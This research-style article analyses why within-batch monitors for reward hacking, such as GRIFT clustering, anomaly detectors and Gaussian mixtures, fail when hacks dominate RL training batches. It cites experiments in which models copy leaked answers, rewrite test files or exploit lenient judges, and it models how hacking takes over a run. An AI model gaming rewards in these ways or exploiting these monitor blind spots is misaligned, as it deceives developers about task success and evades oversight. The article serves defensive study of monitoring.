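# Why behaviour monitors break down when misbehaviour becomes the majority

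## What do behaviour monitors assume about how common misbehaviour is?

A behaviour monitor is a program that examines what an AI model does and flags apparent misbehaviour. Developers can run one during training, often to catch reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Many of these monitors have no labelled examples of hacking. They group a model's outputs or pick out the unusual ones, so they depend on an assumption, often unstated, about how common misbehaviour is.

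In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the result a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning and the answer, and training processes rollouts in batches. For a maths problem, the scorer usually compares the final answer with a stored one; for a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* that nothing in this process supervises the reasoning, so a model can earn full reward without solving the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the scorer as a lossy compression of what the developer wants. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same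 reward, and training favours the fabrication where it is easier to produce.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built such a case on purpose. They put the correct answer in front of each maths problem, disguised as the problem's ID number, and trained small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on these problems. One problem, about the triangles that the corners of a cube can form, had the ID number 24, which was also the answer. The model wrote out a reasonable-looking solution, reached a wrong intermediate result, and then switched to 24 as if correcting a slip. To tell copying from solving, the researchers replaced the leaked number with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed.

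That test depends on knowing where the flaw is. In an ordinary training run nobody planted the flaw, so the rollouts have no labels. Developers also can't count on closing every loophole beforehand. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) note in *SimHack* that training environments become more difficult to harden as they grow more complex, and that intervening during training gives models an incentive to disguise their hacks.

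### The mixture equation

A batch that contains both honest rollouts and hacks has a simple mathematical description:

Q = (1 − h)G + hB

G is the probability distribution of honest rollouts, B is the distribution of hacks, and Q is the distribution of all rollouts the model currently produces. The hack share h is the fraction of the model's rollouts that are hacks, so a rollout drawn from Q comes from B with probability h and from G with probability 1 − h. With h = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains about 100 hacks.

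Most monitors work on numbers computed from a rollout, such as its length or the model's internal activations, and the same equation holds for those numbers. The observed rollouts are samples from Q, but the other three quantities, h, G and B, are unknown and can all change during training.

Statisticians know this equation from anomaly detection, the search for observations that deviate from some notion of normal. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) write it with a "contamination rate" in place of the hack share and allow any rate between 0 and 1. The problem statement in Diop's *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) restricts the rate to less than one half. Studies of contaminated data typically consider rates from 0% to 20%, according to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*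 (2025). We therefore can't infer much from good results in that literature about a run in which most rollouts are hacks.

### From unlabelled rollouts to a verdict

Clustering represents each rollout as a point in space and looks for groups of nearby points. To find two groups, the common K-means algorithm places two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. K-means doesn't label the groups, so the labels have to come from somewhere else. One option is to label groups by size. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection Using Clusters* (Leung and Leckie, 2005) looked for attacks in network traffic by building clusters that cover most of the data, then labelling everything inside them normal and the small remainder abnormal. The other option is to inspect examples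 from each group. GRIFT (Gradient Fingerprint), the method of Wang, Pham and colleagues, clusters rollouts by the gradients they induce in the model and has a stronger language model judge 16 examples from each group.

Anomaly detection in the narrower sense needs no second group. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point in a region where normal data are improbable. A detector estimates how densely the data fill each region, gives high scores to points in sparse regions, and flags every score above a threshold. The theory assumes that normal data are concentrated in a small part of the space, while anomalies may lie anywhere (the "concentration assumption"). The detector should measure density under G, but an unlabelled batch only provides samples from Q, which is nearly the same as G while h is small. Setting the threshold can involve a further guess about how common outliers are.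 In the Python library scikit-learn, the user can control the threshold through the "contamination" parameter, the expected share of outliers.

Mixture fitting tries to estimate the parts of the equation. Lauer, in *A Mixture Approach to Novelty Detection Using Training Data with Outliers*, assumes one distribution for normal items and a deliberately broad one for outliers, and can estimate them with the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm. EM alternates between computing the probability that each item came from each distribution and refitting the distributions with those probabilities as weights. The fit classifies every item and also gives an estimate of h. A textbook variant by Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004), in *Anomaly detection*, assumes from the start which behaviour is common, because it begins with every point in a "majority" distribution and moves a point to the anomalous one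 only when the move changes the likelihood of the data by more than a set amount.

### Three assumptions

These methods draw on three assumptions that are easy to run together.

1. The two kinds of behaviour can be told apart in whatever the monitor measures.
2. Misbehaviour is the smaller group.
3. Both groups are large enough to find.

The first concerns G and B, not h. If the two distributions coincide on the chosen measurement, the monitor will fail at any hack share. For example, Wang, Pham and colleagues found that on logic questions from a law-school admission test, hacking rollouts averaged 2,382 characters and honest ones 2,263 at an early checkpoint. They saw no clear pattern in word or sentence counts either. A monitor that uses only length would do badly on these questions throughout training.

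Leung and Leckie state the second assumption alongside the first and describe how it fails. In a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with requests, malicious connections can become about as numerous as normal ones, which makes unsupervised detection difficult. Detection may fail even when misbehaviour is still a minority. scikit-learn's user guide *Novelty and Outlier Detection* warns that outliers in the training data must not form a dense cluster, because the available estimators look for outliers in sparse regions. Rollouts that all exploit one leaked answer could plausibly be similar enough to form such a cluster well before they make up half the batch.

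The third assumption matters to any method that has to describe both groups. In a batch of 400 rollouts with h = 0.92, only 32 are honest. K-means set to find two groups will always return two, but it may split the large group in half instead of isolating the 32, if that gives a smaller total squared distance between rollouts and their group centres. Anomaly detectors don't have this problem, because they can in principle flag a single odd rollout.

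The assumptions therefore fail at different points in a run. Early on, there may be too few hacks for clustering to find. Around h = 0.5, both groups are plentiful and conditions are best for clustering with inspection, but any rule that labels the smaller group as hacks will have its labels reversed once hacks become the majority. Near h = 0.9, honest rollouts are scarce, and the second and third assumptions both fail.

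### Within-batch monitors and fixed monitors

Everything above concerns within-batch monitors, which learn what is normal from the same rollouts they judge. A fixed monitor's parameters and threshold are set before the model produces the rollouts it judges. scikit-learn makes a closely related distinction between outlier detection, which fits a detector to data that already contains outliers, and novelty detection, which fits it to clean data and applies it to new observations. In novelty detection, the anomalies can form a dense cluster, provided it lies where the clean data were sparse.

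Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a fixed monitor in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, starting from a coding model that hardly ever hacked. A separate language model wrote examples of hacking and of honest problem-solving, and they trained the monitor on the internal activations these examples produced in the coding model. They then froze the monitor and applied it to a later version of the coding model, which hacked frequently after 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

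Whether a monitor is fixed or within-batch depends on where its decision boundary comes from, and both kinds can measure the same quantity. Wang, Joshi and colleagues use an effort score, which measures how early in its reasoning a model can already earn the reward. They compare this score with the model's average score before training, which makes the monitor fixed. To look for unknown loopholes, they run K-means on the same scores, which makes it within-batch. A frozen scorer that flags the top 5% of each batch is also within-batch, because its threshold depends on the scores in that batch.

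The hack share can therefore affect a within-batch monitor's results, since the monitor can pass a rollout in one batch and flag an identical one in another if the other rollouts differ. A fixed monitor gives identical rollouts the same result in any batch. However, Ruff and colleagues caution that a learned model of normality becomes unreliable if normal data change, and training is meant to change the model's behaviour.

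### Measuring a monitor when the hack share moves

Researchers judge a monitor by comparing its flags with labels from another source, such as the swapped-number test. For now, hacks are the positive class. The true positive rate, t, also called recall, is the fraction of hacks that the monitor flags. The false positive rate, f, is the fraction of honest rollouts that it flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged rollouts that are hacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

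AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest rollout, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that honest rollouts tend to score higher than hacks. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report an AUROC of 0.995 for identifying individual hacking tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), excluding passages that only consider an exploit. A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise false alarms. After they chose a threshold for whole responses, the monitor caught every labelled hack among 553 responses but also flagged 14 responses labelled honest, although ten of those contained passages that a language-model judge had marked as related to hacking.

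As *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) observes, the two rates t and f do not depend on how common the positive class is, while precision does. The same independence holds for AUROC, as long as G, B and the monitor stay the same. F1 inherits the dependence from precision. Writing it out in terms of the two rates gives

F1 = 2ht / (h(1 + t) + (1 − h)f)

A monitor that flags everything without examining it has t = 1 and f = 1, so the formula reduces to 2h/(1 + h). This gives 0.18 at h = 0.1 and 0.96 at h = 0.92.

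The table compares this empty strategy with a hypothetical monitor that catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts, whatever the share of hacks. The last two columns make the same comparison with honest rollouts as the positive class.

| Hack share | F1 for hacks: the monitor | F1 for hacks: flag everything | F1 for honest: the monitor | F1 for honest: flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
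| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The monitor's F1 for detecting hacks rises from 0.59 to 0.88 as hacking becomes more common, even though the monitor itself doesn't change, and by the end flagging every rollout scores higher. If honest rollouts are the positive class instead, the same monitor appears to get much worse. This is because F1 ignores correct negatives, so almost any monitor scores well when positives are common, and even small error rates lower the score sharply when positives are rare.

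A reader who does not know which class is positive can therefore badly misread a published score. Wang, Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 0.16 for GRIFT on maths problems at a checkpoint where 92% of rollouts were hacks, but they do not state the positive class. If hacks are positive, recall must be about 0.09, so the monitor missed roughly nine hacks in ten. If honest rollouts are positive, 0.16 is close to the 0.15 that a monitor would get by calling every rollout honest. The second reading seems more likely, because their appendix uses "positive" for the non-hacking cluster.

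One fix is to compute F1 at an agreed reference hack share instead of the actual one. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does this with a "calibrated F1", which replaces the real ratio of negatives to positives in the formula with a chosen one. At an even split, the hypothetical monitor above scores 0.84 in every row. This method assumes that t and f stay constant. But a within-batch monitor is refitted to each batch, so both rates can change with the hack share, and a calibrated score from an early checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

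## How often, and how fast, does hacking take over a training run?

The share of hacks can change a within-batch monitor's error rates, so it matters how high that share climbs and how long it stays low. In several experiments with small open models, hacks became the majority of rewarded rollouts within tens or hundreds of training steps, while very similar training in others produced hardly any hacks.

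### Measured hack shares

Wang, Pham and colleagues tracked hacking on three kinds of task while testing GRIFT. For maths problems (from the BigMath dataset) and programming problems, they planted a loophole by hiding the answer in the prompt. They planted nothing in the law-school logic questions (AR-LSAT), because a model can earn reward on a multiple-choice question by guessing. For those questions, they counted a correct answer with faulty reasoning as a hack. Some of these hacks require no learning, since a random guesser is sometimes right.

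In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task with a deliberately weak scorer. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, but the scorer checks only the last pair. Every prompt includes a hint that starts wrong but ends with the correct pair, so copying it earns full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and wrong answers, so hacking was already common when reinforcement learning began.

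*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can rewrite both. It earns reward if the test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original problem, so they know which rewarded responses are hacks.

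| Source | Task | Model | Hack share | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pham and colleagues | Maths, leaked answers | Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | Step 20 |
| Wang, Pham and colleagues | Programming, leaked answers | Qwen2.5-3B | 81% | Step 300 |
| Wang, Pham and colleagues | Logic questions | Qwen3-4B | 78.3% | Step 30 |
| Moya and colleagues | Digit replacement | Qwen2-0.5B | 56.2%, rising to 97.8% | Over 20 rounds |
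| Khalifa and colleagues | Countdown, after fine-tuning on some hacks | Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% or 85.0%, depending on sampling | After training |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Countdown, reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-3B | About 60% | After training |

These percentages have different denominators. The figures from Moya and colleagues are shares of responses the scorer accepted. As a share of all responses, hacks rose from 39.1% to 97.2%. The figures from Wang, Pham and colleagues also appear to cover only rewarded responses, because their swapped-answer test applies only to responses that were correct with the true answer in the prompt. Their maths model, trained without intervention, got 67.9% of test problems right when the answer was leaked, but only 5.7% stayed correct when they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. Hacks therefore made up about 62% of all its responses and 92%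 of the correct ones, and the higher figure is the relevant one for a monitor that examines only rewarded rollouts.

Steps also differ in size. Each round in the digit task contained 16 responses, so the whole run used only 320. Other experiments below use 256 or more responses in a single step.

Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96.3% of responses when it always took its most likely next token, and in 85.0% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Training uses sampled rollouts, so the hack rate in a monitor's input would have been closer to 85%.

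That model had seen very few hacks before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, though o4-mini had not been prompted to cheat. Models fine-tuned on this data almost never hacked at first, but most began exploiting the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the hacks from the data and repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the few hacks in the data caused the later takeover.

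The hacks that took over were also nearly identical. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's hacks disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which had no fine-tuning on hacks, changed the target number every time. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it changed the target to 175, which it could make. So a batch dominated by hacks can contain one trick repeated hundreds of times, the dense cluster that scikit-learn's user guide warns about.

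### Runs in which hacking stays rare

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Six never learned to hack, and they improved at the actual game. Even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data, Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers suggest differences in earlier training as one explanation, but they did not test it.

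Hacking can also level off well short of a takeover. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the fraction of hacks. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hack share of about 19%. Llama3.2-3B, which had resisted the 1.2% mixture, reached about 80% with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks, and got there sooner at higher fractions.

Hacking also takes over less often, and later, when the problems are easier. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests. Without a monitor, every run on their hard dataset ended up hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easy one. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy data. These percentages are shares of runs, so they don't show that hacking settled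 at a lower level within each run. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so hacking was probably not just delayed in the runs it hadn't taken over.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from loopholes that researchers built or knew about in advance. None of these papers gives a hack share for a production training run. Khalifa and colleagues note that in frontier environments, measuring the true reward is expensive and requires judgement, and the infrastructure is private. The papers cite only qualitative evidence from companies. For example, Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

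### A simple model of the takeover

The replicator model from evolutionary theory explains why hacking can seem absent for a long time and then spread quickly. Suppose the AI can either make an honest attempt, which earns the reward with probability a, or hack, which earns it with probability b. Each training step multiplies the probability of each strategy by e^(η × its average reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the two probabilities to add up to one.

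The rescaling cancels out in the odds of hacking, h/(1 − h), which leaves

new odds = old odds × e^(η(b − a))

Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(h/(1 − h)) after t steps = ln(h/(1 − h)) at the start + st, where s = η(b − a)

In continuous time this is the replicator equation, dh/dt = sh(1 − h), under which the log-odds of hacking rise at a constant rate s. The log-odds are about −4.6 at a hack share of 1%, 0 at 50% and +4.6 at 99%, so the rise from 1% to 50% takes as long as the rise from 50% to 99%. With s = 0.1, each takes 46 steps. On a linear scale, most of the first 46 steps look uneventful, because the share takes 24 of them to rise from 1% to 10%.

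A correct honest answer and a successful hack earn the same reward. Hacking spreads in this model only because honest attempts fail more often, which fits the results on easy data. The language model Wong and colleagues used initially solved about 20% of the hard problems and 49% of the easy set. If hacks always work, the gap b − a is 0.80 on the hard problems and 0.51 on the easy set, so a takeover on the easy set should take about 1.6 times as long. Hacking stops spreading if honest attempts improve until they succeed as often as hacks.

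### Where measured runs depart from the model

This model is a simplification, and some measured runs don't follow it. The accuracy results of Wang, Pham and colleagues allow a rough check, because they tested an early checkpoint with both leaked and swapped answers. At step 10 on maths, the model answered 42.0% of problems correctly with leaked answers and genuinely solved 30.5%. Hacks therefore made up about 27% of its correct answers, and this share rose to 92% by step 20. The log-odds rose by about 0.34 per step. This is consistent with a straight line, but two points are too few to test that.

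The programming run does contradict it. By the same calculation, hacks made up about 60% of correct answers at step 20 but only 81% at step 300. If the share started below 50%, a straight line through the first 20 steps would put it above 99% by step 300. Instead, growth slowed sharply. A monitor on such a run would face a hacking majority for a long time but still have a fair number of honest rollouts to work with.

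Moya and colleagues derive the growth rate for a more realistic case, in which every update changes parameters that all responses share. Let q be the hack share among accepted responses, z its log-odds, and p the probability that the scorer accepts a response. Then

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × (leakage + qD)

D measures how much the parameter changes that favour hacks differ from those that favour correct answers, and it is never negative. Leakage measures a side effect of learning the task. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, and negative if they favour correct answers over hacks.

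Hacking grows at a constant rate only by coincidence. The term qD grows with the hack share, so hacking can accelerate. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the scorer comes to accept nearly everything, which slows growth again. In the digit task, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, which reduced this factor about 36-fold. If leakage is negative enough, it can reverse the growth.

The starting share of hacks also affects how visible the damage is. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues started with hack shares of 10%, 30% and 50% among accepted responses. Correctness rose throughout the run that started at 10%, rose and then fell in the 30% run, and fell from the beginning in the 50% run. Reward rose in all three, so a developer who tracked only reward could not have told them apart.

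The derivation assumes exact gradients, whereas most of the experiments above use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal. If 97% of responses are hacks that earn the reward, about 78% of groups of eight will consist entirely of hacks and provide no signal. This is another reason for growth to slow near the top.

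The simple model also fails when hacks are very rare. In it, hacking grows smoothly from any starting share above zero, but training can only reinforce responses that the model being trained produces. With one hack in every 100,000 responses and 256 responses per step, a hack would appear about once in 390 steps, and many runs would end before the first one. This could explain why some models never learned to hack, and it is an obvious reason to measure how often a model hacks before training it.

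### Predicting the onset before training

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a prediction based on that frequency. They trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and used another language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the untrained model produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per step gives the pattern's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded hacks per step. For example, if the model produces a pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, a step of 256 responses should contain about six rewarded hacks.

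Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's error rate alone predicted the correct pattern in six of them, and the model's own frequency alone did so in two. The researchers then set up six runs in which these two factors pointed to different patterns, and exposure predicted the correct one in all six.

The step at which exploitation began was also roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The simple growth model predicts a weaker effect. In that model, doubling a small starting share makes hacking reach a given threshold a fixed number of steps earlier, about seven if s = 0.1. Part of the difference may arise because the judge's error rate affects the speed of growth as well as the starting point. Lyu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that exploitation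 begins after a roughly fixed number of rewarded hacks. In the main runs, the patterns exploited first had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded hacks when exploitation began.

These results depended on artificially raising the frequency of the 14 patterns. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of them. Three control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps, and neither did any of the runs on easy problems. The researchers attribute the difference between easy and hard problems to GRPO's scoring. On hard problems, an accepted hack is often the only rewarded response in its group, so it received about 2.6 times as much weight as on easy problems.

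In several runs, one hack spread first, and then a second that the judge accepted more often overtook it. The distribution of hacks, B in the mixture equation, can therefore change substantially after hacking has become established.

Deng and colleagues predict the onset of majority hacking, meaning the first step at which at least half of all rollouts are hacks. This is closer to what a monitor's designer needs. In their 325 training runs on programming problems, a higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily mean an earlier onset. This is compatible with the exposure result, because Lyu and colleagues mostly compare patterns competing within one run, while Deng and colleagues compare different models and training settings. With the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts per problem could move the onset considerably.

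The simulator SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack, and any other outcome for each training problem. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and uses them to adjust the log-odds. An outcome on one problem can change the probabilities on all the others, by amounts learned from real runs. SimHack therefore resembles the replicator model, with a growth rate that depends on what each batch happens to contain.

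Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict eight training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because runs of the same set-up can reach 50% hacking at quite different steps. One set-up, with a lower learning rate than the rest, has an error of exactly zero under both methods. Any run that never reaches 50% is assigned the final step as its onset, so hacking probably never became the majority in most of that set-up's runs. SimHack's average error for the other seven set-ups is 12.9%.

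Predictions like these can help delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orderings of the training problems, and hacking became the majority 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Putting the easiest problems first tended to make this happen sooner, even though Wong and colleagues found that easier data reduced hacking. This may be because the ordering leaves the hard problems for the end, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks.

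EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tried a cheaper method that uses fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning to anticipate hacking. The two methods above require researchers to recognise the hacks in advance, because SimHack learns from rollouts that a detector has already labelled, and exposure is defined only for a pattern that someone has thought to look for. Neither predicts when an unknown loophole will take over a training run.

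For such a loophole, the time available depends on how fast hacking grows once it appears, which varies widely. At the pace of the BigMath run, hacks would grow from 10% to 50% of rewarded rollouts in six or seven steps. A developer who ran a monitor only every 20 steps could miss this growth and first examine the run when most rewarded rollouts were already hacks.

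## Why do clustering and mixture models fail when almost every rollout is a hack?

When almost every rollout in a batch is a hack, a clustering model can fit the data better by splitting the hacks into groups than by separating them from the few honest rollouts. GRIFT's developers give this as the reason its F1 on maths problems fell from 0.77 at step 5 to 0.16 at step 20. Their explanation fits the mathematics of clustering but not some of their own figures.

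### How GRIFT sorts rollouts

GRIFT rests on the idea that copying an answer and working it out involve different computations inside the model, even when the text looks much the same. It looks for the difference in gradients. A gradient lists how strongly, and in which direction, each of the model's parameters affects the probability of a given response. Wang, Pham and colleagues work in six steps:

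1. They compare the outputs of neighbouring layers of the model and choose the five layers whose output differs most from that of the layer before.
2. They attach LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, to those layers and compute each rollout's gradient for the adapters only.
3. They multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which shortens it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between rollouts, and scale the result to length 1. This is the rollout's fingerprint.
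4. They run K-means on the fingerprints with two groups.
5. A stronger language model, GPT-5.3, reads the 16 rollouts nearest each group's centre and marks each one as a hack, a non-hack or unclear. It doesn't know what the loophole is. The group with the higher proportion of non-hacks becomes the honest group.
6. They compute a score for every rollout from its distances to the two centres.

Choosing layers improves accuracy as well as speed. On the AR-LSAT logic questions, it raised F1 at step 5 from 0.73 to 0.83 and cut the average time per rollout from 10.2 minutes to 2.8.

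The score in the last step is

S = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

where d₁ is the squared distance to the centre of the hacking group and d₂ the squared distance to the centre of the honest group. S is above 0.5 exactly when the rollout is nearer the hacking centre, and K-means uses the same rule to assign rollouts to groups. The score can therefore rank the rollouts within a group, but it can't repair a bad division.

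### The collapse on maths problems

Wang, Pham and colleagues compared GRIFT with three simpler methods on the maths run. Two also use clustering, one on text embeddings (numerical summaries of the text's meaning) and one on hidden states (internal activations from the layers GRIFT selects). The third is a linear classifier trained on hidden states with labelled examples.

| Method | F1 at step 5 | F1 at step 10 | F1 at step 15 | F1 at step 20 |
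|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clustered embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Clustered hidden states | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Classifier with labels | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

GRIFT was the best method up to step 15. At step 20, when 92% of rewarded rollouts were hacks, all three clustering methods collapsed, although they use quite different measurements. This suggests a common cause, which the researchers attribute to extreme imbalance leading clustering to produce groups of more equal size.

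They dismiss the classifier because its score stayed near 0.5 throughout. But their scores probably treat honest rollouts as the positive class. If so, the classifier's 0.52 at step 20 is far above the chance level of about 0.15, and it was the only method in the table that could still identify honest rollouts reasonably well.

### Why K-means cuts through the majority

K-means groups points to minimise their scatter, which is the average squared distance between each point and the centre of its group. Suppose that hacks and honest rollouts each form a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that the two centres are a distance D apart. If a fraction h of the rollouts are hacks, separating the two kinds correctly lowers the scatter by h(1 − h)D² compared with leaving everything in one group.

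K-means could instead ignore the difference between the kinds and cut both clouds in half, along a plane through both centres. The average point in each half lies σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, from the plane, so this cut lowers the scatter by 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ². The correct division is better only if

h(1 − h)D² > 0.64σ²

which means that D must be greater than 0.80σ/√(h(1 − h)). That is 1.6σ at h = 0.5, 2.9σ at h = 0.92 and 8σ at h = 0.99. A pair of clouds that K-means separates easily in a balanced batch can therefore defeat it in a lopsided one, even if neither cloud has moved. The formula gives the same result for h and 1 − h, so a batch with 1% hacks is as difficult as one with 99%.

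This comparison overstates how well K-means works, because it considers only two of the many possible cuts. A theorem in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) shows that the best symmetric cut of two equally large Gaussian groups runs between them if the total variance along the line joining their centres is greater than the variance in any other direction. Round groups always meet this condition, so K-means should cut between them when they are equally large, even if they are close.

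With unequal groups, the boundary is still at right angles to the joining line, but it moves into the larger cloud. This shift brings many hacks closer to a centre but leaves a few honest rollouts further from theirs. The exact position follows from the rule that a K-means boundary always lies halfway between the two group centres. The table shows the result for very large samples, with honest rollouts as the smaller group.

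| Distance D | F1 for honest rollouts, h = 0.5 | Size of smaller group, h = 0.92 | Honest share of that group | F1 for honest rollouts, h = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.93 | 33% of batch | 24% | 0.38 |
| 4σ | 0.98 | 15% of batch | 53% | 0.69 |
| 5σ | 0.99 | 9% of batch | 91% | 0.95 |

At a distance of 3σ, just past the simple formula's threshold, K-means puts a third of the batch in the "honest" group, and three quarters of that group are hacks. The failure is gradual, but the split is still useful because nearly all the honest rollouts are in the smaller group. A reviewer looking for them could ignore the other two thirds of the batch.

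Real fingerprints are unlikely to form round clouds. Rollouts also differ by subject, length and style, and if one of these produces a spread larger than σ, K-means is more likely to split the rollouts along that direction, leaving hacks and honest rollouts mixed in both clusters. With a spread of 2σ in some direction unrelated to hacking, the simple threshold at h = 0.92 doubles to 5.9σ. But if the hacks all repeat one trick, as in the Countdown runs, their cloud may be very tight. Splitting it would then reduce the K-means error only slightly, so K-means could separate the honest rollouts at a smaller distance.

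Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, reach the same scaling without assuming Gaussian groups. For two groups that each fit inside a ball, they show that the best K-means division is exactly correct whenever the centres are more than 2 + 2/√c ball radii apart, where c is the smaller group's share. This threshold is 4.8 radii for equal groups, 9.1 for a share of 8% and 22 for a share of 1%. They also construct cases showing that growth with 1/√c is unavoidable in general.

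A more robust method, such as K-median clustering, can make matters worse. K-median uses plain distances instead of squared ones, which reduces the influence of a few extreme points but also of a small group that lies far away. For points on a line, Li and Cao's guarantee for K-median requires a distance of 2 + 1/c radii, where c is the small group's share of the points. That is 14.5 radii at a share of 8% and 102 at 1%.

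K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, which statisticians call the "uniform effect". Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006) described it in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, where they studied how the true sizes of groups affect K-means. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) notes that most variants of K-means have the same weakness. It cites a report that the effect is stronger in fuzzy K-means, which lets each point belong partly to several groups.

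Spectral clustering, which runs K-means on a compressed version of the data, doesn't avoid the problem either. According to *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* (2026), its separation requirement becomes very restrictive when the smaller group's share shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The paper proposes a remedy, but it helps most when there are many more observations than dimensions, whereas GRIFT's maths test set has 440 problems and its fingerprints have 1,024 dimensions.

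### Why Gaussian mixtures don't solve the problem

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a weighted sum of Gaussians, and the EM algorithm estimates their weights, centres and spreads. The mixture can therefore represent a group that contains 8% of the rollouts, which k-means can't do. *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails* (Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues, 2016) explains why by deriving k-means from a mixture. If all the Gaussians are round with the same fixed spread and that spread shrinks to zero, each point goes to the nearest centre, and the weights no longer affect the result.

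The weights make a large difference. For the two round clouds above, a mixture with the correct parameters places the boundary at a distance of

D/2 + (σ²/D) ln(h/(1 − h))

from the centre of the hacks. With h = 0.92 and D = 3σ, this is 2.3σ, while the K-means boundary is only 0.6σ from the same centre. The mixture's F1 for honest rollouts would be about 0.80 instead of 0.38.

Raykov and colleagues found a similar gap on 4,000 two-dimensional points they generated from three well-separated round groups of equal radius, which contained 69%, 29% and 2% of the data. They measured agreement with the true groups by normalised mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. K-means split the largest group and scored 0.48, while a Gaussian mixture scored 0.98.

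But that mixture had advantages that a training monitor lacks. EM started from the true parameters, and even the smallest group had about 80 points in a two-dimensional space. A batch of 256 rollouts with h = 0.98 contains about five honest ones, and roughly one batch in nine contains two or fewer.

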